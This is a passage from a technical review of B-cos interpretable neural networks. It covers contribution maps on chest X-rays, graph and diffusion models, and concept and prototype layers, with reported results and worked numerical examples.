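| Stride of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stride of 1, then BlurPool | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three methods multiply the values by fixed numbers and add nothing, so the decomposition remains exact. Blurring the finished map would also hide the grid, but it would have the same drawback as SmoothGrad. Anti-aliasing requires extra computation, since a convolution with a stride of 1 has four times as many positions to process.

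### The energy-based pointing game

The researchers used two public datasets in which boxes mark the diseased areas. The RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge has 26,684 X-rays labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia. VinBigData has 15,000 X-rays in which 17 radiologists marked 14 types of abnormality. A patient can have several of these at once, so the network produces a separate contribution map for each abnormality. The training doesn't need to change, because B-cos networks already treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

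The boxes make it possible to test localisation on real images. The energy-based pointing game works like the grid pointing game, with the boxes in place of the correct tile:

(positive contribution inside the boxes) / (positive contribution in the whole image).

A map that spreads its contributions evenly scores the share of the image that the boxes cover, which the 2025 paper gives as 11.65%.

An accurate map can still get a low score. If the network relied on a text marker on the film, for example, an accurate map would highlight that marker.

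### Localisation with and without the grid

The 2025 version of the paper compares B-cos maps with LayerCAM, a method related to GradCAM, applied to an ordinary network. The table gives the scores of ResNet-50 models on the pneumonia data. Oversampling means training the network on more of the rarer pneumonia cases.

| Network and explanation | Plain training | Augmentation and oversampling |
|---|---|---|
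| Ordinary network, LayerCAM | 23.78% | 26.16% |
| B-cos | 11.16% | 15.35% |
| B-cos with FLCPooling | 28.25% | 21.14% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 21.47% | 25.75% |

With plain training, the unmodified B-cos map did no better than a map spread evenly over the image. Both pooling methods improved it greatly, but only FLCPooling with plain training beat LayerCAM. The grid mattered much less on VinBigData. With plain training, LayerCAM scored 22.0% there, the unmodified B-cos network 28.0% and the version with FLCPooling 29.0%. Kleinmann and colleagues suggest that the tighter framing of the lungs in these images made localisation easier.

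The scores also depend on whether the diagnosis was right. For the network with FLCPooling and plain training, 39% of the positive contribution fell inside the boxes when the network detected the pneumonia, but only 8% when it did not. The map of a missed case is therefore unlikely to help a radiologist find the disease.

A revised version of the paper repeats the comparison with more architectures, 15 training runs per model, and ASAP in place of FLCPooling. It starts from converted networks, so the setup differs from the 2025 one. It also measures overlap (mean intersection over union), which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the boxes, divided by their combined area. Each cell below gives the pointing game score, then the overlap, both in per cent.

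| Data and architecture | Ordinary, GradCAM | B-cos | B-cos, BlurPool | B-cos, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, ResNet-50 | 16.3 / 4.4 | 24.1 / 4.7 | 20.1 / 10.6 | 21.1 / 9.6 |
| Pneumonia, ConvNeXt-Base | 15.3 / 18.7 | 18.6 / 1.4 | 20.1 / 2.1 | 21.9 / 2.0 |
| VinBigData, ResNet-50 | 9.4 / 9.2 | 9.4 / 2.3 | 9.0 / 5.4 | 9.9 / 5.2 |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 14.9 / 17.3 | 12.3 / 2.3 | 14.6 / 4.6 | 11.4 / 2.3 |
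| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-Base | 14.1 / 15.6 | 13.2 / 1.6 | 16.2 / 4.6 | 13.4 / 2.8 |
| VinBigData, DenseNet-121 | 5.3 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 1.9 | 7.1 / 4.3 | 7.2 / 3.1 |

The large gain of 2025 did not reappear. For the pneumonia ResNet-50, both anti-aliasing methods now lower the pointing game score, and elsewhere the changes are small or mixed. But BlurPool increases the overlap in all six rows and more than doubles it in four. This fits the explanation of the grid, because gaps between bright dots reduce the highlighted area inside a box but need not change the share of the contribution that falls there.

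GradCAM on ordinary networks has higher overlap in five of the six rows, perhaps because its coarse blobs resemble boxes more than a detailed map does. In the pointing game, the unmodified B-cos maps beat GradCAM in three rows, tie in one and lose in two. These results are much weaker than those on ImageNet grids, where B-cos maps were well ahead of every post-hoc method.

### Diagnosis accuracy

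In the 2025 paper, the B-cos ResNet-50 performed almost as well as the ordinary one on the pneumonia data. With light augmentation, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 84.2% and the B-cos version 83.9%. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of cases found, were 64.3% and 63.2%. On VinBigData, the F1 scores were 43.9% for the ordinary network and 43.7% for the B-cos version.

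The revised version reports a larger loss for DenseNet-121 on VinBigData.

| DenseNet-121 | F1 | Mean average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.9% | 52.1% | 85.0% |
| B-cos | 33.7% | 49.0% | 92.6% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 32.9% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 33.1% | 47.7% | 92.5% |

F1 depends on the probability threshold above which the network labels a case positive, while average precision and AUROC depend only on how it ranks the cases. A badly placed threshold could therefore explain much of the 13-point gap in F1, but not the drop in average precision. The B-cos networks did better on AUROC, however. Anti-aliasing itself had little effect on performance, lowering F1 by less than a point here and accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points in single runs on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 trained from scratch.

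Kleinmann and colleagues call the maps suitable for clinical use based on the box scores and their own inspection of examples, but no clinician judged the maps. In a blinded study, medical experts ranked B-cos vision transformers above ordinary ones, but on other biomedical images. No one has tested whether the X-ray maps help radiologists catch a wrong diagnosis.

### How a graph network stays dynamic linear

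A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node starts with a list of features, such as the type of atom. Each layer of a graph neural network updates every node's features using information from its neighbours, so after three layers a node's features reflect all the nodes within three steps of it.

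*B-cos GNNs* builds on the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which simply adds up the neighbours' features:

new xᵢ = F(xᵢ + sum of xⱼ over all neighbours j of node i).

In an ordinary GIN, F is a small network with ReLUs and biases, but the B-cos version uses a stack of B-cos transforms. The addition is linear because it multiplies each neighbour's features by 1 and every other node's by 0, and these numbers depend only on the shape of the graph. Since F is dynamic linear, combining it with this linear step makes the whole network dynamic linear too. To classify the graph, a last stack of B-cos transforms scores each node, and the network adds up the scores.

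For example, take a chain of three atoms, carbon–oxygen–carbon, with the features (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen. The network has one layer, made up of a single B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8), and adds up the unit's outputs for the three atoms.

| Atom | Sum with neighbours | Dynamic weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon | (1, 1) | (0.594, 0.792) | 1.386 |
| Oxygen | (2, 1) | (0.537, 0.716) | 1.789 |
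| Second carbon | (1, 1) | (0.594, 0.792) | 1.386 |
| Total | | | 4.561 |

Each of these outputs mixes several atoms, so an atom's contribution is the total of its shares in all the outputs. The first carbon enters its own sum and the oxygen's, so it contributes 0.594 + 0.537 = 1.131, and the second carbon contributes the same amount. The oxygen enters all three sums and contributes 0.792 + 0.716 + 0.792 ≈ 2.299. The three contributions again add up to 4.561.

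For deep networks, a backward pass computes one contribution for every feature of every node. Each node's total is the sum of its features' contributions, and the nodes with the highest totals form the explanation. The separate contributions can also be informative. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, some contributions in the corners of the image came from the features that encode position, not brightness.

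Other graph networks take the average or the maximum over neighbours, or weight them by attention. *B-cos GNNs* leaves these to future work. Averaging should keep the explanation exact, because each node's number of neighbours is fixed for a given graph.

When a graph has edge features, the node contributions alone do not add up to the prediction. Some molecular datasets record the type of each bond, and the B-cos network adds a vector for the bond to the neighbour's features. The contribution maps cover only nodes, so they leave out whatever the bond vectors add to the output. Positional embeddings in vision transformers leave a remainder of the same form.

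### Accuracy of B-cos graph networks

The paper compares B-cos networks with ordinary GINs and with GSAT, a graph network that learns to mask out irrelevant edges. All B-cos models in the table use B = 2, and each F1 score is an average over five training runs.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | B-cos | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | Tell two five-node shapes apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-halo-benzene | Identify a chemical ring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
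| MNIST-75sp | Recognise handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PATTERN | Find nodes in a hidden pattern | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 | Predict activity against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV | Predict inhibition of HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The B-cos network scores 8 and 6 points lower than the ordinary network on the two datasets of real molecular measurements, and no lower on the artificial tasks. It scores 7 points higher on the digits, but in another comparison in the same paper the ordinary network reaches 0.89 to 0.90 there, which would halve the gain. The GSAT figures come from retrained models that did not reach their published performance.

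Too little non-linearity may explain part of the loss on molecules. The B-cos transform is the only non-linear step in these networks, so at B = 1 their node updates are linear. Raising B from 1 to 2 improved F1 on NCI1 from 0.581 to 0.703, and higher values lowered it slightly. In the image networks, which also had MaxOut, accuracy peaked at B = 1.25.

### Graph explanations with a known answer

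In three of the datasets, the designers know which nodes should matter. BA-2Motif attaches either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring to a random graph, and those five nodes are the ones that should matter. The di-halo-benzene dataset, which the researchers built themselves, attaches a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to a random molecule. The class depends on which halogen is used (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) and how far apart the two atoms are on the ring, so the network has to combine atom types with the shape of the graph to tell all nine classes apart. The nodes that should matter are the ring's six carbon atoms and the two halogens.

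If the right answer has k nodes, the test takes the k nodes with the highest contributions and computes the Jaccard score, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If seven of the eight highest-ranked atoms are correct, the two sets share seven of nine distinct atoms, so the score is 0.78.

The comparison includes Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer, a post-hoc method that searches for the edges that matter most to a prediction. Both explain the ordinary GIN.

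| Method | BA-2Motif | Di-halo-benzene | MNIST-75sp | Milliseconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 291–327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 61–78 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.4–0.7 |
| B-cos | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.6–1.2 |

The B-cos explanations are clearly the best on all three datasets and take about a millisecond. But the paper does not apply the post-hoc methods to the B-cos networks, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the network and how much from the explanation method. GNNExplainer may also be at a disadvantage because it scores edges while the test ranks nodes.

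The researchers note that this test measures an explanation's plausibility, meaning its agreement with the expected answer, rather than its faithfulness to how the network decides. In BA-2Motif, a network could learn to recognise only the house and classify every graph without one as a ring. A faithful explanation for a ring graph might then not highlight the ring. The digits raise a similar doubt, because the expected answer includes only the bright regions, but an empty region can also help to tell a 3 from an 8.

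Raising B improved the explanations further. On the datasets where the relevant nodes are known, the probability that a relevant node outranks an irrelevant one rose to around 95% at B = 2 and approached 100% at B = 3.

### Decomposing a generated image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with an image of pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by a prompt. The same network carries out every step, taking the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number as input.

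Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, rebuilt Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used diffusion model, with B-cos layers to measure how much each word of the prompt contributes to the finished image. In a classifier, the decomposition explains a single logit. Here it has to explain a whole image of 64 by 64 pixels with six colour channels, or 24,576 numbers, in terms of the prompt.

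The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which works like the attention layers described earlier except that the queries come from the image and the values come from the prompt. Within each step, the layer's output is therefore a dynamic linear function of the word vectors. Bernold and colleagues turned the value matrix into a B-cos layer so that training would push its weights to align with the word vectors.

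The decomposition covers the whole generation process. Each step receives the image from the step before, so a word's early contribution carries through to the final image. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.4 from the noise, and each step halves its current value and adds 0.3 from the prompt.

| | From the noise | From the prompt | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After step 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
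| After step 2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The prompt contributes 0.45 to the final pixel over both steps. The other 0.1 comes from the starting noise and can't be attributed to any word. The real model has other contributions that don't come from words, including the encoding of the step number and constants in the formula that links one step to the next. The word contributions therefore don't add up to the pixel's full value, even though they cover every step.

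Several changes keep the remainder small. Many diffusion models add fresh noise after each step, so the researchers used DDIM, a sampling method that can run without it. At each step, the network predicts the clean image instead of the noise to be removed, and it uses the six-channel encoding for both its input and its output. The model works directly on pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion normally works on a compressed version of the image. It also takes a separate vector for each piece of a word. The usual text encoder, CLIP, mixes information between words, which would make it harder to tell what each word contributed.

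### How much of the image the prompt accounts for

To estimate what the remainder hides, Bernold and colleagues reconstructed the part of the image that comes from the prompt alone. For the prompt "a penguin with green hat", this reconstruction was noticeably darker than the generated image. They then divided each colour value by the sum of that value and its inverse, the same correction that turns B-cos weights into colours.

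The corrected picture closely matched the generated one, with a mean squared error of 0.0045, or a typical error of about 0.07 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Bernold and colleagues conclude on their poster that the decomposition captures the complete diffusion process, but the evidence for this is limited. The error was measured on one image made in 4 steps, while the sample images for the quality comparison took 25. The correction also rescales the picture to make up for missing brightness, so a close match shows that the prompt's share has the right colours, but not that it makes up most of the image.

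### Scores for the words of a prompt

Computing a separate map for each of the 24,576 output values would take far too long, so the researchers add up a word's contributions to all pixels and channels, which takes a single backward pass. A word's relevance score is the absolute value of this sum divided by the total of the absolute values for all words in the prompt, so the scores add up to 100%.

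Averaged over the training captions, nouns scored much higher than function words.

| Word | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| flamingo | 27.8% |
| banana | 20.6% |
| penguin | 17.1% |
| cat | 15.6% |
| to | 4.2% |
| a | 3.0% |
| stock | 1.3% |

The low score for "stock" makes sense because the word usually refers to a photograph's licence. In another case, the prompt asked for a shark but none appeared in the image, and the word "shark" scored 0.18%. Bernold and colleagues propose using such low scores to detect images that need regenerating. They show this only on examples and do not measure how often a low score coincides with a missing object.

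A word's high score does not show that the model drew what the word describes. In one picture, the researchers suspect that "flamingo" produced a purple cloud. The formula can also miss a word's effect on colour. If a word lowers a pixel's red value by 0.2 and raises the inverted red value by 0.2, the two contributions cancel in the sum. The six channels of a correctly encoded pixel always add up to 3, so the score divides up a total that contains no information about the picture. A map of each word's contributions to each pixel would avoid this, but the poster lists pixel-level attribution as a next step.

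### The cost in image quality

The researchers compared an ordinary diffusion model with three B-cos versions. They trained on 100,000 captioned images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins for about three days on one graphics card. They compared the models using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones.

Bernold and colleagues say B-cos and ordinary models gave similar results overall, but that predicting the clean image reduces quality. Leaving out the CLIP encoder slightly improved the score. They acknowledge in the conclusion that the interpretable design currently generates worse images. All of these models are small, so the comparison does not show how a full-size B-cos image generator would perform.

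The B-cos version that produced the best images predicted the noise instead of the clean image and kept the CLIP encoder, but its explanations were poor. Its reconstruction from the prompt looked like noise. Even with the starting noise added back, a penguin's orange beak and feet came out bright blue. The marker at the end of the prompt contributed more than any word, and the 70 empty positions that pad a short prompt together supplied about 45% of the total contribution.

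## From pixels to concepts: B-cos networks with concept and prototype layers

A contribution map shows where in an image the evidence for a class lies, but not what the network recognised there. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) discusses a photograph of basketball players that its network classified as volleyball, with logits of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball. The contribution maps for the two classes do not explain the confusion, because the network could have recognised a highlighted player as a bare arm, a jersey or a person.

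*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) divides concept-based models into three parts: a backbone that computes hidden features, a step that turns the features into concepts people can understand, and a step that combines the concepts into a prediction. FaCT, SIC and COMIX all use a B-cos network as the backbone. FaCT learns its concepts with an autoencoder, while SIC and COMIX compare the input image with training images.

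### A sparse autoencoder inside a B-cos network

At each position in an image, a hidden layer outputs a vector of features, and a single feature may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary, and these patterns serve as the concepts. The encoder computes how strongly each pattern is present, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the patterns in those amounts.

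Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take a trained B-cos network, keep its weights fixed and train an autoencoder on the outputs of one layer. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, which all classes share. In most of the models, at most 16 or 32 concepts can be active at any one position. For a feature vector z, the autoencoder computes

u = TopK(ReLU(Gz)), ẑ = Hu.

G and H are learned matrices, and u holds the activation of each concept. TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the others to zero. The remaining layers of the network then process the rebuilt vector ẑ instead of z. Because these layers are dynamic linear, the logit of a class is

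w(ẑ)ᵀẑ = w(ẑ)ᵀHu = Σₖ (w(ẑ)ᵀhₖ) uₖ,

where hₖ is column k of H. Each term of the sum is one concept's contribution.

Each activation uₖ also splits into pixel contributions, because TopK, like ReLU, multiplies each value by 1 or 0, which keeps the encoder dynamic linear.

For example, suppose a network has two concepts, "wheel" and "yellow", and processes a photograph of a school bus.

| Concept | Activation | From the upper half | From the lower half | Weight for "school bus" | Contribution |
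|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Logit | | | | | 4.0 |

Multiplying the pixel parts by the weights and adding the results gives the ordinary contribution map, with 0.3 + 1.65 = 1.95 for the upper half and 1.5 + 0.55 = 2.05 for the lower half. The map is therefore the sum of one map per concept. In a real network, a concept has a separate weight at every position.

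### Biases and reconstruction error

A standard sparse autoencoder, as described in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), subtracts a constant vector from its input, adds a bias in the encoder, and adds the constant vector back when it reconstructs the input. FaCT's autoencoder leaves out all of these constants, which would add a remainder.

The other possible gap is the reconstruction error, because the rebuilt vector only approximates the original. Suppose the original vector in the example was (3, 2, 0.5) and the rebuilt one is (3, 2, 0). If the later layers still used the original and gave its third feature a weight of 0.6, the logit would be 4.3, and 0.3 of it would not be attributed to any concept.

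Methods that extract concepts from a trained network must accept such a mismatch or reduce it. *FACE* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that pushes the extracted concepts to agree with the model's decisions. FaCT discards the original vector and computes the logit from the rebuilt one, so the logit is 4.0 and the concepts account for all of it. The explanation is exact for the new network, but the information lost in rebuilding the vector reduces accuracy.

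The loss in accuracy is modest. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks, across the tested layers of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, a ResNet-34 lost less than 1 point. The autoencoder also adds little computing time. Processing 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds with it and 104 seconds without it.

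For vision transformers, the chain probably still has a gap at the pixel end, because FaCT builds on B-cos transformers that use positional embeddings.

### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

A concept is useful to a reader only if it stands for the same thing in different images. Earlier tests compared concepts with object parts that people had outlined, but nobody had outlined a "shoreline" or the white stripe on a dog's face. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose the C²-score, which relies on DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, to judge similarity:

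1. For each image that activates the concept, average DINOv2's features over all pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of these averages for every pair of images, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly.
3. Subtract the similarity that a concept with random maps would get on the same images.

The last step matters when comparing methods that find separate concepts for each class. Random maps scored 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because images of one class resemble each other anyway.

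The table compares FaCT's concepts with the individual features, or channels, of the unmodified B-cos networks.

| Network and layer | B-cos channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, third of four blocks, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50, last block, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, third block, birds | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, last block, birds | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than those of CRAFT, a post-hoc method that extracts concepts for each class separately. The consistency score depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity, so it could undervalue a concept that DINOv2 does not distinguish well.

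### Ratings by 38 volunteers

To test whether people could understand the concepts, the researchers sampled 200 concepts and 60 channels from DenseNet-121 networks, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Volunteers saw the ten images that activated each most strongly and rated how interpretable it was from 1 to 5. In both layers, they rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the channels. For late-layer concepts, every volunteer's ranking correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38 volunteers.

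Each FaCT concept was also shown to some people with pixel maps and to others without. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show one concept, for image backgrounds, that rose from 2.0 to 5.0, and another, for upward curves, that rose from 1.8 to 4.3. However, the plotted comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Because ratings are noisy, concepts chosen for their low scores would tend to score higher when rated again, even if the maps did nothing.

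The volunteers judged whether a concept seemed to have a clear meaning. They didn't have to state the meaning or predict which new images would activate the concept.

### Deleting concepts

The researchers also tested the contributions by removing concepts, most important first, and recording how far the logit and the accuracy fell. Unlike the similar test of self-explaining networks, this one does not favour the model by construction, because FaCT's later layers recompute their weights after each removal. Deleting "wheel" in the example could therefore change the logit by something other than a drop of 1.8.

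FaCT's contributions produced steeper drops than gradients or Sobol indices. Sobol indices estimate importance from the network's outputs for many random combinations of concepts, and the comparison put them at a disadvantage. CRAFT normally uses 32 sampling designs for its few concepts per class, but with thousands of shared concepts the researchers had enough compute for only 4, and even that took over 32,000 runs of the network per image.

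In early layers, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they store the average feature vector, which a standard autoencoder would keep in its biases. Like the image edges in the CIFAR-10 networks, they receive their exact share of the logit but reveal little about a particular image. When the researchers protected them from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, and FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking of the other concepts.

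### What the concepts add to the volleyball case

In the basketball photograph, concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while one other concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. Much of the evidence was therefore common to both sports, which the two contribution maps could not show. CRAFT, applied to a ResNet-50 and the same photograph, found separate "floor" concepts for the two classes, with nothing to indicate that they were related.

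No concept shown in this example supplied more than 14.7% of the positive contributions to a logit, so the complete explanation has many small terms. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues picked the six concepts from the twelve strongest for each class.

### SIC: similarity to support images

Some networks explain a decision by pointing to similar training images. ProtoPNet, the best-known example, compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models usually rely on post-hoc maps to show what a prototype represents, and that several studies have questioned whether those maps are reliable. A B-cos backbone replaces these maps with exact contributions.

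*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier with three support images per class. A B-cos network turns each image into a vector of 128 features, and a ReLU sets negative features to zero. After every training epoch, the method groups each class's training vectors into clusters and selects the training image nearest to each cluster's centre as a support image. The vectors of these images are the support vectors.

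For an image with feature vector f, the logit of class c is

μ_c = b + Σᵢ sim(f, vᵢ)/T,

where the vᵢ are the support vectors of the class, b is a fixed constant and T is a temperature. The similarity is a B-cos transform with B = 2 that uses vᵢ, scaled to length 1, as its weights. In the following example, f has length 90 and T is 30.

| Support image | Cosine similarity | Contribution to the logit |
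|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 2.43 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Sum, before adding b | | 3.78 |

Neither f nor vᵢ has negative entries, so none of the contributions can be negative. A support image can therefore never count as evidence against its class, though it may contribute nothing.

The B-cos backbone lets a reader trace each similarity back to the pixels of the test image. It also explains the support vectors, because a support vector's similarity to itself equals its length, which splits into contributions from the pixels of the support image. A reader can compare the resulting pixel maps for the two images to see which parts matched. Wolf and colleagues argue that B-cos explanations also satisfy a standard set of axioms for attribution.

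### Accuracy and debugging with SIC

The researchers tested SIC on Pascal VOC (photographs that can contain several types of object), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and the RSNA chest X-rays. The X-ray figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for each class.

| Dataset and backbone | Ordinary | B-cos | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, DenseNet-121 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
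| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Pascal VOC, transformer | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| Stanford Dogs, ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 78.7% | 79.1% |

The Pascal VOC results are weak evidence of how much accuracy SIC loses. Most of the dataset's 20 object types are absent from any given photograph, so if the accuracy counts each yes-or-no answer separately, always answering "no" would score above 90%. On the dog images, a harder test, SIC scored 3.7 points below the ordinary network and 2.1 points below the plain B-cos network. SIC has no ImageNet result, and it has to recompute the support vectors of every class during training.

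FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, tests explanations by removing or swapping body parts. Its "completeness" score measures whether an explanation identifies the parts that matter, not whether its contributions add up to the model's output. SIC scored 0.97 on completeness, compared with 0.89 for plain B-cos and 0.75 for ProtoPNet. On "correctness", which measures how well an explanation ranks the parts, SIC scored 0.72, plain B-cos 0.69 and ProtoPNet 0.24. BagNet, which classifies small patches and adds up the results, scored higher on correctness, at 0.76, but reached only 62.3% accuracy on the dog images.

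The support images can reveal problems that a single contribution map would miss. For "TV/monitor", one support image had high contributions from a keyboard, which suggests the network had learned to associate keyboards with monitors. In the X-ray model, two support images from opposite classes had almost the same vector, and the contribution map for one of them covered most of the image. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the model had not yet separated the classes well.

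Other interpretations are less certain. One network barely recognised a cat with one visible eye, and the researchers inferred from the support maps that the network had learned to look for two eyes. They did not test this by covering or adding an eye.

### COMIX: a vote among training images

*COMIX* compares single features instead of whole vectors. For each class, it selects the features of the last hidden layer that carry the most information about whether an image belongs to the class. It then classifies a new image in four steps:

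1. Find the training image with the most similar feature vector and take its label as a provisional class.
2. Look up the selected features for that class.
3. For each of these features, find the training images whose value is closest to the new image's value.
4. Let each of these training images vote for its own class, and predict the class with the most votes.

The explanation shows the dynamic weights of each selected feature for the new image and for its matches. For a photograph of a Bombay cat, seven matches were Bombay cats and one was a boxer dog, which shows that one feature did not separate the two breeds.

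The B-cos backbone makes each feature's value traceable to pixels, but the prediction can't be divided exactly among the pixels because it is a vote rather than a sum. A match is also based on a single number, which can be the same in two images for different reasons, so readers have to judge from the maps whether the highlighted regions really correspond. The provisional class is another weakness, because it depends on all the features and determines which few of them the explanation shows. The paper lists this preliminary selection as a limitation.

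With a vision transformer as the backbone, COMIX usually costs accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary | B-cos | COMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.3% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 79.6% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| Cars | 90.7% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% | 77.8% | 74.3% |

The loss on birds depends on the backbone. With four convolutional networks, COMIX was at most half a point below the plain B-cos version.

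In a test that adds pixels in order of importance, COMIX scored 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the best post-hoc method. It did slightly worse than the post-hoc methods in a test that deletes pixels instead. The post-hoc scores come from an earlier publication, so differences between the networks may account for part of either result.

An advantage of relying on stored examples is that the user can replace them. A hospital, for instance, could use a trusted collection of its own images without changing the method.

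### How much of the computation becomes visible

SIC and COMIX describe only the last hidden features and how the model compares them, so they do not show how the backbone recognised a dog's head. FaCT can place autoencoders at several depths and use the same algebra to split a late concept into contributions from earlier ones. In one network, an early "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of the activation of a late "wheel" concept. However, FaCT shows the computation between two autoencoders only as a set of weights, without the steps that produced them.

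FaCT's concepts also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Dictionaries trained with different numbers of active concepts had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. Each dictionary gives an exact decomposition, but the decompositions use partly different concepts.

### Who names the concepts

The autoencoder outputs numbered concepts, and a person names them (for example, "wheel") after looking at images and maps. Software can also suggest names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to score how well English words match each image, then looks for words whose scores are most similar to the concept's activations. For each of the six concepts in the volleyball case, the researchers chose the best of three suggestions, which gave "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". Their own descriptions were "people in sports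 shirts" for the "rugby" concept and "limbs" for the "flexible" one.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as sets of examples and shows that finding the unit for a concept and finding the concept for a unit can give different answers. For example, a unit that responds to every fox and to many red cushions detects foxes reliably, but "fox" describes it poorly.

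Ding (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, instead chooses concepts such as "bear head" in advance and uses other models to label them in the training images. A second autoencoder then captures whatever these concepts leave out, and its own concepts again have no names.

A reader can misname a concept even when its contribution to the logit is exact. For example, if they call a concept "jersey" but it responds to bright fabric, their account of the decision will be wrong. The volunteers also gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate.

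## What an exact decomposition guarantees and what it does not

For any one input x, a B-cos network without positional embeddings computes its output as W(x)x. Böhle and colleagues call W(x) a faithful summary of the network's computations. The description fits because W(x) is the product of the matrices that the layers apply for that input, and the contributions of the input values add up exactly to the output. The method doesn't use sampled images, as LIME does, or a reference image, as Integrated Gradients does. Anyone who has the network can repeat the calculation and check the sum.

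The second fact is worth much more than the first, because almost any model has weights that add up to its output.

### Many decompositions have the same sum

For any function f and any input x other than zero, the weights f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² reproduce the output exactly, because xᵀx = ‖x‖². For example, the earlier B-cos unit with B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0) outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4). The formula gives the weights (0.216, 0.288), and 0.216 × 3 + 0.288 × 4 = 1.8.

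| | Weights | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weights of the unit | (0.6, 0) | 1.8, 0 | 1.8 |
| f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² | (0.216, 0.288) | 0.648, 1.152 | 1.8 |

The formula attributes 64% of the output to the second feature, even though the unit multiplies that feature by zero. The formula's weights are also perfectly aligned with the input. An explanation can therefore be both complete and aligned while containing no information about the network except its output. In an image classifier, the formula would give every class the same map, scaled by a different number.

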